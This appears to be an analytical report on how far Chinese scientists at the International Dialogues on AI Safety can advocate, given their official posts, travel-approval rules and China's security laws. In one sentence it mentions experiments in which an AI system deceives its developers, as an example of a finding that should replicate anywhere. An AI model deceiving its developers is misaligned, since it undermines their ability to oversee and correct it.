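# How far Chinese AI scientists can advocate in international safety dialogues

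## What are the dialogues, and what does it mean to advocate or to broker?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of unofficial meetings at which scientists from China and the West discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and usually sign a joint statement. The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The four founders of the series attended: Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), the participants spent the three days discussing how to stop AI-enabled attacks from harming whole societies, and signed a statement on cyberattacks and biological misuse.

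Yao is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and of its College of AI, and has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Xue Lan, a policy scholar who first signed at the 2024 Beijing meeting, directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance.

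These men speak at the dialogues as individual experts, but at home they work in a party-state, a system in which Communist Party bodies lead the government, the universities and the research institutes. How far they can advocate in front of foreigners depends partly on the kind of meeting and partly on what "advocate" means.

### An unofficial channel

Diplomats call an unofficial meeting of experts from rival states a Track II dialogue. The experts may know ministers and advise ministries, but they speak for themselves. If officials attend in a private capacity, the meeting is usually called Track 1.5. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) is a manual for people who want to run such meetings on AI. It is the nearest thing to a design document for IDAIS, because Fynn Heide, who signed the first statement, went on to lead the organisation behind the series. For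 the same reason, it is better evidence of the organisers' intentions than of their results.

According to the manual, much of the effect is likely to come in private, when participants go home and talk to their institutions. A public text can also change what each side believes about the other. Suppose Chinese and American developers would each accept a burdensome safety measure if they thought the other would too, but each believes the other does not care, so neither adopts it. A text with names from both countries shows each side that serious people on the other side are worried, and each side knows that the other has read it too. Guest and colleagues hoped that this common knowledge would keep either country from skipping safety measures out of a belief that the other would not reciprocate.

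This argument has a gap, because the people who must believe in reciprocity are those who make decisions, which scientists do not. The manual itself advises organisers to ensure that participants understand the limits of each other's influence, so that trust survives when someone's institution acts against the views they expressed in the dialogue.

The usual precedent for these dialogues is the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together to discuss nuclear weapons. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits Pugwash with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The size of that influence is open to argument, because governments had their own reasons for signing the treaties and Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted an IDAIS meeting. Guest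 and colleagues drew some discouraging lessons from Pugwash as well. Some Pugwash figures lost standing at home for talking to the enemy, and the Johnson administration kept its distance for fear of political attack. Soviet participants were also closer to their government than American participants were to theirs. Guest and colleagues expected a similar imbalance with China, and thought it might limit what Chinese participants can say and change how others interpret their words.

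IDAIS is one of several dialogues. R. David Edelman, who features in Brookings' *From Geneva*, has spent seven years in a separate US–China Track II dialogue on AI and national security. IDAIS differs in that it centres on computer scientists and publishes what they agree on.

### How an IDAIS meeting runs

The series has met five times:

- October 2023: Ditchley Park, near Oxford
- March 2024: Beijing
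- September 2024: Venice
- July 2025: Shanghai
- April 2026: London

Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang convened the first meeting, and the series still relies on their names. The staff work began at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in AI safety. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI Staff, 2023), FAR.AI organised and facilitated the Ditchley Park event with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. Heide and Conor McGurk then built the Safe AI Forum as a project inside FAR.AI. It had become an independent American non-profit by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

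The Safe AI Forum works with local partners on each event. In Shanghai these were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and in London the partner was the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A month before the London meeting, Heide took a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua to discuss AI safety, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The Chinese side has thus been both a founder and a host, which is a stronger position than that of a guest invited by Westerners.

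The known funding comes from American philanthropies. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses* lists two grants totaling $1,167,513. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, specifically for the dialogues. The Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to IDAIS.

This follows the manual's advice to use funders with no strong partisan leaning and no hawkish or dovish line on the other country. Pugwash had suffered for neglecting this, because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom American critics thought biased towards communism. But a funder that is neutral between Washington and Beijing may still have a position on AI. Open Philanthropy made its grants under a programme on potential risks from advanced AI, so the funders, like the organisers, start from the view that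 the danger is serious.

Guest and colleagues recommended inviting people who want to solve the problem, have good connections to the groups the dialogue is meant to influence, and will look beyond official positions. These criteria are sensible for a productive meeting, but they also make agreement among the participants weak evidence of what Chinese or Western scientists in general think.

The guests don't all come from universities, either. The signatories IDAIS names include the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research, who both signed in Beijing, and a researcher from the American developer Anthropic, who signed in Venice. A senior manager at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, also signed in Venice, which puts that meeting close to the line between Track II and Track 1.5.

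The participants write the statement at the meeting. On the first day in Beijing, they discussed technical and governance questions and agreed on a text, which they presented to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second day. IDAIS itself reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". In Venice, policymakers including the former Irish president Mary Robinson joined on the second day to hear the proposals. In Shanghai, the scientists again presented their text to senior Chinese officials and company executives.

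Participants sign by name, so anyone who cannot accept a sentence has to get it changed or not sign. The final wording is therefore likely to be something the most constrained participant can accept. Readers who see only the final text cannot tell which sentences participants removed.

A smaller problem is that the London statement's English original and official Chinese translation, both published by Tsinghua University, do not match everywhere. The stakes are "trillions of dollars" and "millions of lives" in the English but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. This looks like a translation error rather than a political choice, but it is a reason to check both versions before basing an argument on a single phrase.

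### Four roles for an expert

Whether these scientists "advocate" depends on what the word means. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes four roles for scientists, using the example of a visitor who wants to know where to eat in an unfamiliar town. An issue advocate steers the visitor to one restaurant. A science arbiter answers the visitor's factual questions, such as which places are open. An honest broker provides a guide to all the restaurants and leaves the choice to the visitor. A pure scientist explains nutrition and takes no interest in where the visitor eats.

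All four exist around AI policy. Yao was a pure scientist in 1982, when he showed how two parties can compute a joint result without revealing their private data to each other. He was not working toward an AI agreement. Four decades later, Yao and the other Venice signatories asked for ways to check developers' safety claims while preserving privacy, and mathematics of that kind may help.

Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence to which about 100 experts contributed. The report comes close to science arbitration, describing what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work. It gives no specific policy recommendations, according to *Yoshua Bengio*, a Transformer article on the launch of the 2026 edition.

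Russell is one of the clearest examples of an issue advocate. At the first dialogue, Bengio said that developers should demonstrate the safety of their approach before they train or deploy a system. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's centre, CHAI, quotes Russell as adding that if developers cannot do this, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

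Good examples of the honest broker are scarcer. Guest and colleagues come close in one part of their manual, where they list measures a dialogue might discuss, from licences for the largest training runs to the tracking of computing clusters. They add that reasonable people can disagree about whether any of these is desirable. But few of the options would suit someone who thinks worries about AI safety are overblown. Pielke believed, plausibly, that a group with varied views makes a better honest broker than a single person.

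A person's role depends on the occasion and can change within a day. Transformer distinguishes what Bengio said as chair of the report from what he said as a researcher who favours an international agreement. On 23 September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio openly advocated, telling the Council that it faced an unprecedented threat and that AI companies had no convincing technical solutions.

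Pielke most sharply criticized what he called stealth issue advocacy, in which an expert argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science. It is easy to move from reporting to advocating. Maria Ressa, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told an interviewer that the panel's report offers independent science to every government. In the same answer, as allAfrica printed it, she said that "the cost of waiting is rising".

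By this scheme, the IDAIS statements are issue advocacy, because the signatories narrow the range of choice, whereas an honest broker would widen or at least clarify it. In London, for instance, they asked for a legal compact on dangerous cyber capabilities instead of relying on voluntary commitments alone. So Chinese scientists do advocate, at least in joint written statements.

Zhang and Yao may speak more mildly for themselves than in the text they both signed. In CHAI's 2023 press release, Zhang called on governments and companies to invest heavily in safety research, and Yao spoke of working together as a global community. Neither said in his own words that unsafe systems must not exist, although that text would make developers satisfy a regulator first. Four quotations in one press release are weak evidence of how freely anyone can speak, and temperament could explain the difference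 as well as politics can.

Pielke also thought that the right role depends on whether people share a goal. People in the path of a tornado want the same thing, so a good forecast nearly settles what they should do, but more data will not settle a disagreement about abortion. The London signatories treated AI-enabled attacks as a "common threat" to all states, much like the tornado. States plausibly do share a goal when the threat is terrorists with cyberweapons. They are much less likely to share one on which country should lead in AI, and many safety measures affect both issues.

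### The go-between is a different job

Pielke's honest broker, who surveys policy options, is different from a go-between, who carries views between governments that are not talking directly. People often confuse the two because "broker" ordinarily means a middleman. In 1967 two Frenchmen, the Pugwash scientist Herbert Marcovitch and Raymond Aubrac, an old friend of Ho Chi Minh, acted as go-betweens when they took American ideas for a bombing halt to Hanoi, with Henry Kissinger as their contact. Nobody wanted a survey of policy options from them, but they needed access and had to repeat accurately what they had heard.

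An honest broker fails if he leaves out an option because those in power dislike it, while a go-between fails if one government stops believing that he has access to the other. Closeness to the state is therefore a handicap for an honest broker but almost a qualification for a go-between. A Chinese scientist with good official connections may be well placed to tell foreigners which options officials would consider, but badly placed to tell them what all of China's options are.

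IDAIS does not set out to broker between governments. Its scientists bring officials their own text, and Guest and colleagues warned organisers against anything that governments could take for unauthorised foreign policy. Some brokering probably happens anyway, whenever a foreign participant hears a Chinese official's reaction in Beijing and describes it at home. The need for it also changes with official relations. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that the American and Chinese governments have begun their own dialogue on AI. Governments that talk directly need messengers less, though they may want more advice on what to discuss.

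### Do the participants form one community?

Pielke's roles describe single experts. For the group, the standard concept is the epistemic community, which the political scientist Peter Haas defined in 1992 as a network of professionals with recognised competence in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members share four things:

- principled beliefs, which give them a reason to act;
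- causal beliefs about what produces the problem and which policies would reduce it;
- standards for judging whether a claim in their field is valid;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning practical work on the same problems in the conviction that people will be better off for it.

When scientists on one side need official tolerance, this does not damage all of these equally. Causal beliefs and standards of validity hold up fairly well. For example, whether an experiment in which an AI system deceives its developers replicates does not depend on whether it is run in Shanghai or Berkeley. Principled beliefs are harder for outsiders to judge, because they cannot tell from a signature whether it reflects conviction, official permission or both.

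The condition most in doubt is the common policy enterprise. It requires members to push for the same measures at home, and to keep pushing after their government has decided otherwise. Someone who needs official tolerance can do this only within limits that officials set and can change. Haas added that members of such a community, unlike members of an interest group, would withdraw from the policy debate if the evidence turned against their causal beliefs. For that too, they must be free to change their minds in public, even when their government would rather they didn't.

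Such a community may still be able to include experts from an authoritarian state. Haas developed the idea largely from the clean-up of the Mediterranean. Algeria, then a one-party state, at first opposed pollution controls because it thought they would slow its industry, but it came to support them as experts who shared the community's views gained influence inside the government. Those experts changed policy even though they needed permission from above. The example may not carry over to AI, however, because states compete for strategic advantage in AI and did not do so over marine pollution.

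## What official posts do Yao, Xue and Zhang hold, and what do the posts ask of them?

The experts in Haas's Algerian case changed policy because they had gained influence inside their government. Yao, Xue and Zhang each have some standing with the Chinese government, but from different sources. Xue holds formal advisory posts. Yao's standing rests more on his science and on public praise from Xi Jinping, China's president and the Party's general secretary. Zhang is a foreign citizen, which bars him from some posts and probably makes it easier for him to leave.

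### The employer they share

All three work at Tsinghua, and the government appoints the university's president. In December 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, gave the post to Li Luming, with the rank of vice minister. Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2023) listed his appointment with those of a new deputy governor of the central bank and a new deputy head of customs.

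University presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment study *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Under the State Council's 2014 personnel regulations for public institutions (*事业单位人事管理条例*), the Party manages both "cadres" (officials and managers) and "talent". Tsinghua is almost certainly a public institution in this sense, so the rule would cover its professors too.

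According to Schwarzman College, the international master's college that Xue now heads, Tsinghua's university affairs meeting chose Wang Youqiang to succeed the college's founding dean. A deputy head of the university Party committee's organisation department, which handles personnel, then announced the choice to the staff. Wang had been Party secretary of Tsinghua's public policy school and a deputy secretary-general of Hangzhou's Party committee. Xue was probably appointed the same way, though his own career has been more academic.

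None of this makes contact with foreigners suspect in itself, and for a dean at Schwarzman it is part of the job. Tsinghua began with American educational influences and has kept up extensive partnerships abroad, and about 80 percent of Schwarzman's students come from outside China, as Singer and colleagues note.

### How advice reaches the leadership

Academics are among the main conduits for policy ideas in China and often advise senior Party leaders. They advise through several channels, which differ in who picks the adviser and what the adviser is obliged to do in return.

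Xue has chaired the national expert committee on AI governance, which advises the Ministry of Science and Technology and published a set of ethical norms for AI in 2021. Its members help write documents that have official weight, unlike statements signed at unofficial dialogues. Because these documents come out in the committee's name, a member who disagrees has to persuade the others before publication or else criticize his own committee afterwards.

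State Council counsellors (*canshi*) are closer to the centre of government, as their office is directly under the cabinet. According to the State Council (2014), they investigate difficult issues, make suggestions to leading officials, propose changes to draft laws and report on public opinion. They also take part in "patriotic united front work", the Party's effort to win the cooperation of people outside its ranks.

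In August 2020 Premier Li Keqiang handed certificates to eleven new counsellors. Xue was not among them, but the ceremony shows what the government wants from the role. According to the State Council's *Premier issues certificates to new counselors and researchers* (2020), Li described the creation of the counsellor system as pioneering united front work, and the head of the Party's United Front Work Department attended. Li also asked the counsellors to look into all kinds of issues, report on them realistically and offer workable solutions. He was asking them to be candid with the government, and none of the functions on the official list involves telling the public that the government is wrong.

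The Inner Mongolia government's *内蒙古自治区人民政府办公厅关于印发自治区人民政府参事工作暂行办法的通知* (2019) gives more detail on the terms. It applies the State Council's national regulation on counsellors to the region, so the national terms are probably similar. The head of the regional government appoints the counsellors, mainly from outside the Communist Party, although Party members are eligible. Candidates must support the Party's leadership and be highly regarded in their field. They must be between 55 and 65 when first appointed, and must leave by 70. Counsellors are therefore typically established figures late in their careers, and officials consult them partly because they are not officials themselves.

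A government can end a counsellor's appointment with a short notice that gives no reasons. In February 2024, the Gansu provincial government removed fourteen counsellors this way in *甘肃省人民政府关于解聘王世钦等同志甘肃省人民政府参事的通知* (2024), with copies to the Party's organisation and united front departments. The counsellors may simply have reached the age limit, and the notice is not evidence that Gansu punished anyone for dissent. But a government that wanted to remove an outspoken counsellor could use the same wording.

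Some experts sit in the legislature, the National People's Congress, or in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets alongside it. Provincial congresses elect most of the legislature's deputies, while the conference's standing committee approves its members. The CPC Central Committee's *中国共产党政治协商工作条例* (Regulations on the CPC's Political Consultation Work, 2022) governs how the Party consults through the conference. Its first principle is the Party's overall leadership, and others are candid discussion and building consensus under political guidance. Members are probably meant to speak frankly before a decision and support it afterwards. The principles leave little room for someone who keeps objecting in public.

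Xue's official profile lists many outside posts but no seat in the national legislature or the national consultative conference. That would fit Inner Mongolia's rules, under which counsellors generally do not also sit in either body.

Academicians, who are members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering, depend less on any one official because existing members elect them and the title normally lasts for life, although the academies can withdraw it. They advise the state on scientific questions, and the title makes officials more likely to listen. It does not protect a laboratory's budget or a deanship, which other people control.

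The internal report (*neican*) is the channel least visible to outsiders. It is an unpublished memo that an expert sends to officials by a restricted route. Experts don't need to be appointed to write one, but they need an institution or a contact to pass it upwards. A leader who likes the memo may write an instruction on it, and the ministries concerned then have to respond. Experts can be much blunter in such a memo than in a newspaper, because only officials will read it.

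In Pielke's terms, an adviser in this system may well be an issue advocate, so long as his audience is the government. If he can reach a minister by memo, he gains little from a newspaper article and may lose the minister's trust by writing one, so he has a reason to keep quiet in public that has little to do with fear. Public silence is therefore poor evidence of private agreement, because foreigners can't see whether a scientist who never criticises AI policy in public does so in memos.

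### Andrew Yao

Yao taught at American universities for many years and was an American citizen when he joined Tsinghua in 2004. In February 2017 the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced that he and the physicist Chen Ning Yang had given up their foreign citizenship and become Chinese citizens, and it moved both from foreign member to full academician. China does not recognise dual nationality, so Yao presumably has no second passport. He changed citizenship late in an already secure career, which suggests commitment to China rather than a need for the job.

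According to Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024), Yao wrote to Xi in 2024, describing his two decades of teaching and research at Tsinghua and expressing his determination to contribute to "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", one of Xi's central slogans. In his reply, dated 11 June, Xi (2024, *习近平给中国科学院院士、清华大学教授姚期智的回信*) thanked Yao for turning his love of country into service. Xi hoped that Yao would lead others in finding China's own ways to train innovative people, promote research across disciplines, and help the country become self-reliant in science and technology.

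In his short letter, Xi praised Yao as a patriotic teacher and asked for training and research. He did not mention artificial intelligence, so he was not endorsing Yao's views on AI safety, though foreigners might easily think he was.

By 19 June, a Party office at Nanjing Medical University Kangda College in Jiangsu had also compiled the letter to Yao as study material for the opening item of a management meeting (*第一议题”学习资料摘编*, 2024). Yao told Zhao (2024), in *President's reply seen as great honor for academic*, that he felt "extremely excited" and "greatly inspired", and that he would do more to nurture talent and interdisciplinary work.

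Xi's praise probably both protects and constrains Yao. Officials would find it awkward to discipline a man Xi had just held up as an example, and a lower-ranking official would hardly dare to do it without approval from above. But a public quarrel between Yao and the government would embarrass Xi, so the reaction could be severe. This is inference, since Yao has never tested it.

But in July 2024, less than a month after the letter, he spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which that year was also a high-level meeting on AI governance. Singer and colleagues quote him as saying that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

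Few Western scientists have described the danger more starkly than Yao did. He spoke inside China, at a conference of some official importance, so the subject was clearly not off limits to him. But in the passage that Singer and colleagues quote, he blamed the nature of computers and "malicious actors" and did not name any government or company. Saying that China's drive for self-reliance in AI was adding to the danger would have been a much harder test of his freedom to speak. The speech doesn't show whether he could have said that, or whether he believes it.

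### Xue Lan

Xue has the most formal access of the three. He took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University, and returned to China in 1996 to teach at Tsinghua, where he later became dean of the public policy school. His official Schwarzman College profile, *薛澜*, lists him as a State Council counsellor and chair of the national AI governance committee. He also sits on the standing committee of the China Association for Science and Technology, the official federation of scientific societies, and helps run a State Council group that evaluates public administration as an academic discipline. *XUE Lan*, from CISS, Tsinghua University, also lists a seat on a national committee for "strategic consultation and comprehensive review".

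It is uncertain whether he still chairs the AI governance committee. The profile lists the post as current, but university profiles often go out of date. Singer and colleagues write that he "was" its chair, though they may only have meant that he held the post when the committee published its ethical norms in 2021.

Xue's foreign posts are unusual for someone so close to the government. He is an adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon and a non-resident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Schwarzman College lists both posts openly. He also sits on the UN's Committee of Experts on Public Administration. According to Tsinghua University's *Xue Lan has been reappointed as a member of the UN Committee*, the UN's Economic and Social Council approved him in July 2025 on the Secretary-General's nomination, in his personal capacity, for a term ending in July 2029.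 So no Chinese body formally chose him for that seat, though a State Council counsellor would be unlikely to take it against his government's wishes.

Xue's posts have not kept him from warning about AI. He and Yao co-authored a 2024 article in *Science* on the possible "irreversible loss of human control" over AI systems. But a public break with officials would probably hurt him more than it would hurt Yao. Yao would still be a Turing Award winner if he lost every post, whereas much of Xue's influence comes from officials asking for his advice. If they stopped asking, foreigners who value his access would also have less reason to listen to him.

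### Zhang Ya-Qin

Zhang's best-documented posts are academic. Besides his deanship, he is a chair professor and a foreign member (*waiji yuanshi*) of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, according to Tsinghua University. The academy uses that title for people who are not Chinese citizens, which is good evidence that Zhang is a foreign national, though his institute does not name the country. He is most likely a US citizen, since he earned his doctorate in the United States and spent many years at Microsoft before becoming president of Baidu.

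If that is right, Zhang cannot join the Communist Party or sit in the legislature, because both require Chinese citizenship. Party discipline therefore would not apply to him directly. He would also have another country to live in and could ask its consulate for help, which Yao and Xue cannot count on. He would still need permission to live and work in China, and Chinese law would apply to him while he is there. The university can replace him as dean as easily as it can replace a Chinese citizen.

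People who count Zhang among the Chinese scientists at an IDAIS meeting are going by where he works and the circles he belongs to, not his nationality. This is reasonable for most purposes, because his influence on Chinese companies and officials comes from his career in China. But because of his nationality, his signature is weaker evidence than Yao's or Xue's of what a Chinese citizen dares to sign.

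In May 2026, Zhang's institute published the full London statement under a headline that named him, and the article introduced him first as a member of the academy. A university under Party leadership would be unlikely to do this if it thought the meeting improper.

### Two contrasts: Fu Ying and Zeng Yi

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which runs a long-standing dialogue with American think tanks on AI and national security. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) lists her as honorary chair of Xue's institute and describes both her and Xue as well connected to Chinese policymakers. As early as 2019, she led work on principles calling for AI to be safe and controllable.

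Foreigners tend to listen to a retired vice minister for hints of what the government thinks, so she is a more natural go-between than any of the scientists. She is less suited to criticizing the government, because a former vice minister is almost certainly a Party member and Party discipline continues after retirement. If she broke openly with the government, she would also no longer be a source of hints about its thinking, which is why foreigners want to meet her.

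Zeng Yi is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. He sits on the national AI governance committee and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models for safety. He has done much of his international work through the United Nations. He served on its High-level Advisory Body on AI and briefed the Security Council on the risks of AI, including possible human extinction.

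Singer and colleagues describe the UN as China's traditionally preferred venue for international engagement. A Chinese scientist who warns about extinction there is taking a strong position, but in a forum his government likes. A meeting run by an American non-profit offers less political protection, so Zeng's career may show a safer way to say much the same thing.

How much any of these people would lose by breaking openly with the government is a matter of judgement. As far as outsiders know, none of the five has lost a post over a statement on AI. This may be because officials tolerate their statements, because the five avoid saying anything officials would find unacceptable, or both.

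| Person | Main posts (documented) | Who fills the posts | Nationality | Likely cost of a public breach (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; dean of two Tsinghua institutes | The academy; Tsinghua | Chinese since 2017, previously American | Deanships, funding and official favour; his scientific reputation would survive |
| Xue Lan | State Council counsellor; chair, or former chair, of the national AI governance committee; dean of Schwarzman College | The premier; the science ministry (inferred); Tsinghua | Chinese (inferred) | Access to leaders, and with it much of his influence at home and abroad |
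| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering | Tsinghua; the academy | Foreign (from his title), probably American (inferred) | His institute and perhaps his right to work in China; he could leave |
| Fu Ying | Head of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy; honorary chair of Xue's institute | Tsinghua (inferred) | Chinese (inferred) | Party discipline, and her value as a go-between |
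| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Institute of Automation; director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance; member of the national AI governance committee | Chinese Academy of Sciences; Beijing authorities (inferred); the science ministry (inferred) | Chinese (inferred) | Research support, his committee seat and official backing for his UN work |

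## What rules and pressures limit what a Chinese scientist says abroad?

Staff at Chinese universities need permission to travel on official business, so a university can influence a trip long before anyone speaks or signs anything. The published rules describe the normal approval process for a professor invited to a meeting like the one in London, but not how officials handled any particular signatory's application.

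### From the invitation to the signature

The process starts with the invitation letter. Tsinghua's document checklist requires it to give the dates, the work to be done and who will pay. Nankai University, in Tianjin, has published a fuller set of rules, *南开大学因公出国（境）管理办法* (2024), which requires the letter to come from the country the professor will visit, on the host's letterhead. If the host has a "special or complex background", the university reviews the application more strictly or sends it to higher authorities. A letter from an American non-profit inviting someone to London might not meet the country requirement, which gives IDAIS a practical reason to have a British partner.

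A Tsinghua University professor applying for a work trip abroad of under 90 days first files a travel plan and then a form explaining why the trip is necessary, according to the university's undated guide, *教职工短期因公出国（境）任务申请（90天（不含）以下）*. On the form, the professor also gives their own political affiliation and that of close relatives, and states whether any of those relatives has foreign citizenship or residence. The department normally posts details of the trip where colleagues can see them for at least five working days.

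A foreign-affairs officer in the department checks the travel form, a more senior colleague approves it, and the university's international office reviews it before the final decision. The heads of a department, usually the dean and the Party secretary, approve each other's trips, so a dean such as Yao or Zhang probably needs a Party official's signature.

Yao was 79 at the time of the London meeting. Under Tsinghua's checklist, also undated, the university does not normally send anyone aged 75 or over abroad on official business. For an exception, the department has to explain in writing why the trip is necessary and who will accompany the traveller. If the rule still applied and Yao travelled as a Tsinghua employee, someone in his department had to argue for the trip, which goes beyond routine tolerance.

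*中国因公出国管理体制及因公护照介绍(2014)* (2017), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes two reviews for official trips abroad. One checks whether the trip has a clear official purpose and real content, and the other checks the traveller's criminal record, work performance and character. Neither officially covers the traveller's opinions, though "character" could be interpreted broadly. Nankai University also refers a trip to higher authorities, when circumstances require, if the meeting involves "important sensitive questions", which its rules do not define. An official could reasonably regard AI safety as harmless, but a more cautious one could consider the meeting sensitive because American foundations are paying for it.

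The travel rules do make allowances for scholars. East China Normal University's 2016 rules apply central guidance that supports academic exchanges by treating them differently from other official travel. Nankai University bases the frequency and length of researchers' trips on the needs of their work, but sets fixed limits for administrators.

Once the university approves a trip, a professor may also need an official passport. Beijing Normal University's April 2026 guidance requires permanent staff to use one for short official trips, while postdocs and non-permanent staff use their own passports. Tsinghua and Nankai both require travellers to hand the official passport back within seven days of returning. Nankai lets foreign employees travel on their own passports, but they still need approval. Zhang's position at Tsinghua is presumably similar.

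A professor could not safely avoid these rules by travelling as a tourist. Nankai forbids staff to do official business on a private passport without permission, and private travel has its own controls. Outlook India's *Why China Is Tightening Exit Rules For Citizens Travelling Abroad* cites a 2023 Reuters report of stricter limits on private trips by civil servants and employees of state-linked enterprises.

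Tsinghua staff attend a safety briefing before going abroad, and those who handle secrets also sign a confidentiality pledge. Nankai's rules require travellers to protect the national interest, avoid damaging the country's image and keep to the approved itinerary.

Neither Tsinghua's guide nor Nankai's rules mention joint statements. IDAIS participants write their text at the meeting, so no office can approve the exact wording beforehand. Unless a participant sends a draft home, he has to guess what his university and the ministries above it would accept. A vague duty to protect the country's image gives him a reason to guess cautiously, and that caution probably affects the wording more than anything on the application form does.

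The scientist must also account for the trip. Tsinghua requires a report within a month, and staff who handle secrets must also complete a debriefing form. At Nankai, the department interviews returning travellers within 30 days and keeps a numbered record. Travellers who break the rules can lose permission for further trips and, in serious cases, can face disciplinary action. Nankai also holds the sending department responsible, so whoever approved the trip has a personal interest in avoiding incidents.

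### When the foreigners come to China

A scientist does not need to apply to travel abroad for a meeting in China, but the host needs permission to hold it. According to rules published by the China University of Mining and Technology, universities cannot approve international conferences themselves. The Education Ministry approves ordinary ones and passes major ones to the State Council. If a conference of any size touches on sensitive or ideological questions, the Education Ministry must first ask the foreign ministry or another ministry for its opinion in writing.

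Tsinghua's conference procedure forbids departments to promise or hold an international conference before it is approved. A conference counts as major if the guests include a former head of state or a serving or retired foreign official of vice-ministerial rank or above. A Tsinghua meeting attended by Mary Robinson, the former Irish president who was at the Venice meeting, would have counted as major. Under Tsinghua's rules on changes, the title, theme, size, place and date should not change after approval. Officials therefore know the subject in advance, but not what the participants will conclude.

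The foreign organiser faces a separate law, the Law on the Management of Overseas NGOs' Activities, which took effect on 1 January 2017 and put the police in charge of supervising foreign non-profits. Under Article 32, Chinese organisations and individuals may not take money from a foreign NGO, or act for it, unless the NGO has registered an office or filed its temporary activity with the authorities. Article 53 leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities or scientific institutes to other rules, but an organisation like the Safe AI Forum does not clearly fit that exception.

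Universities have written their own rules to apply the law. Zhengzhou University of Light Industry's 2021 rules accept proposals only from foreign NGOs that have registered or filed with the police, exclude political activity, and bar departments from working with these NGOs directly without approval. Tsinghua asks departments inviting foreign conference guests to note on the invitation form whether a guest works for an NGO. IDAIS meetings in Beijing and Shanghai have therefore needed willing Chinese partners to deal with such rules as well as to provide local knowledge.

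### Laws that raise the stakes

Universities can withhold a passport or a promotion. National law carries much heavier penalties, and China has extended several of the relevant laws since 2023.

The revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect on 1 July 2023. Article 4 extends the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to other documents, data, materials and items related to national security and interests. The foreign recipient does not have to be a spy agency. Article 33 allows the state security authorities to stop citizens from leaving China if they might endanger national security abroad.

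The revised State Secrets Law took effect on 1 May 2024. It requires people whose jobs give them access to state secrets to get approval before leaving the country. Article 64 also requires official bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would cause some harm if disclosed. An adviser like Xue presumably sees drafts and hears discussions that could count as work secrets.

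Both laws put a scientist at greater risk for sharing facts than for giving opinions. A professor can warn that AI could escape human control without revealing anything secret, but he might break the law by telling foreigners how a Chinese company's unreleased model performed in a test of weapons knowledge, or what a ministry plans to do about the result. Foreign participants would probably learn more from those facts than from another warning, so the laws could make the private discussion less useful even if the public statement stayed the same.

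Under the current version of its disciplinary regulations, in force since 1 January 2024, the Communist Party punishes members who publicly make improper comments on the central leadership's major policies and so damage the Party's unity. Penalties range from a warning to expulsion. The regulations bind only Party members, but the people who approve a non-member's travel may well be members.

In July 2026 Premier Li Qiang signed another regulation, on exit and entry, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). It took effect on 15 September, five months after the London meeting. In Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), Article 4 lets authorities bar citizens from leaving for six months to three years after their return if they broke the law abroad in a way that endangered national security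 and interests. It also lets authorities bar people whose breaches of technology-export rules may endanger China's industrial or technological security, and it sets no time limit on these bans. Under Article 6, officials need not tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security.

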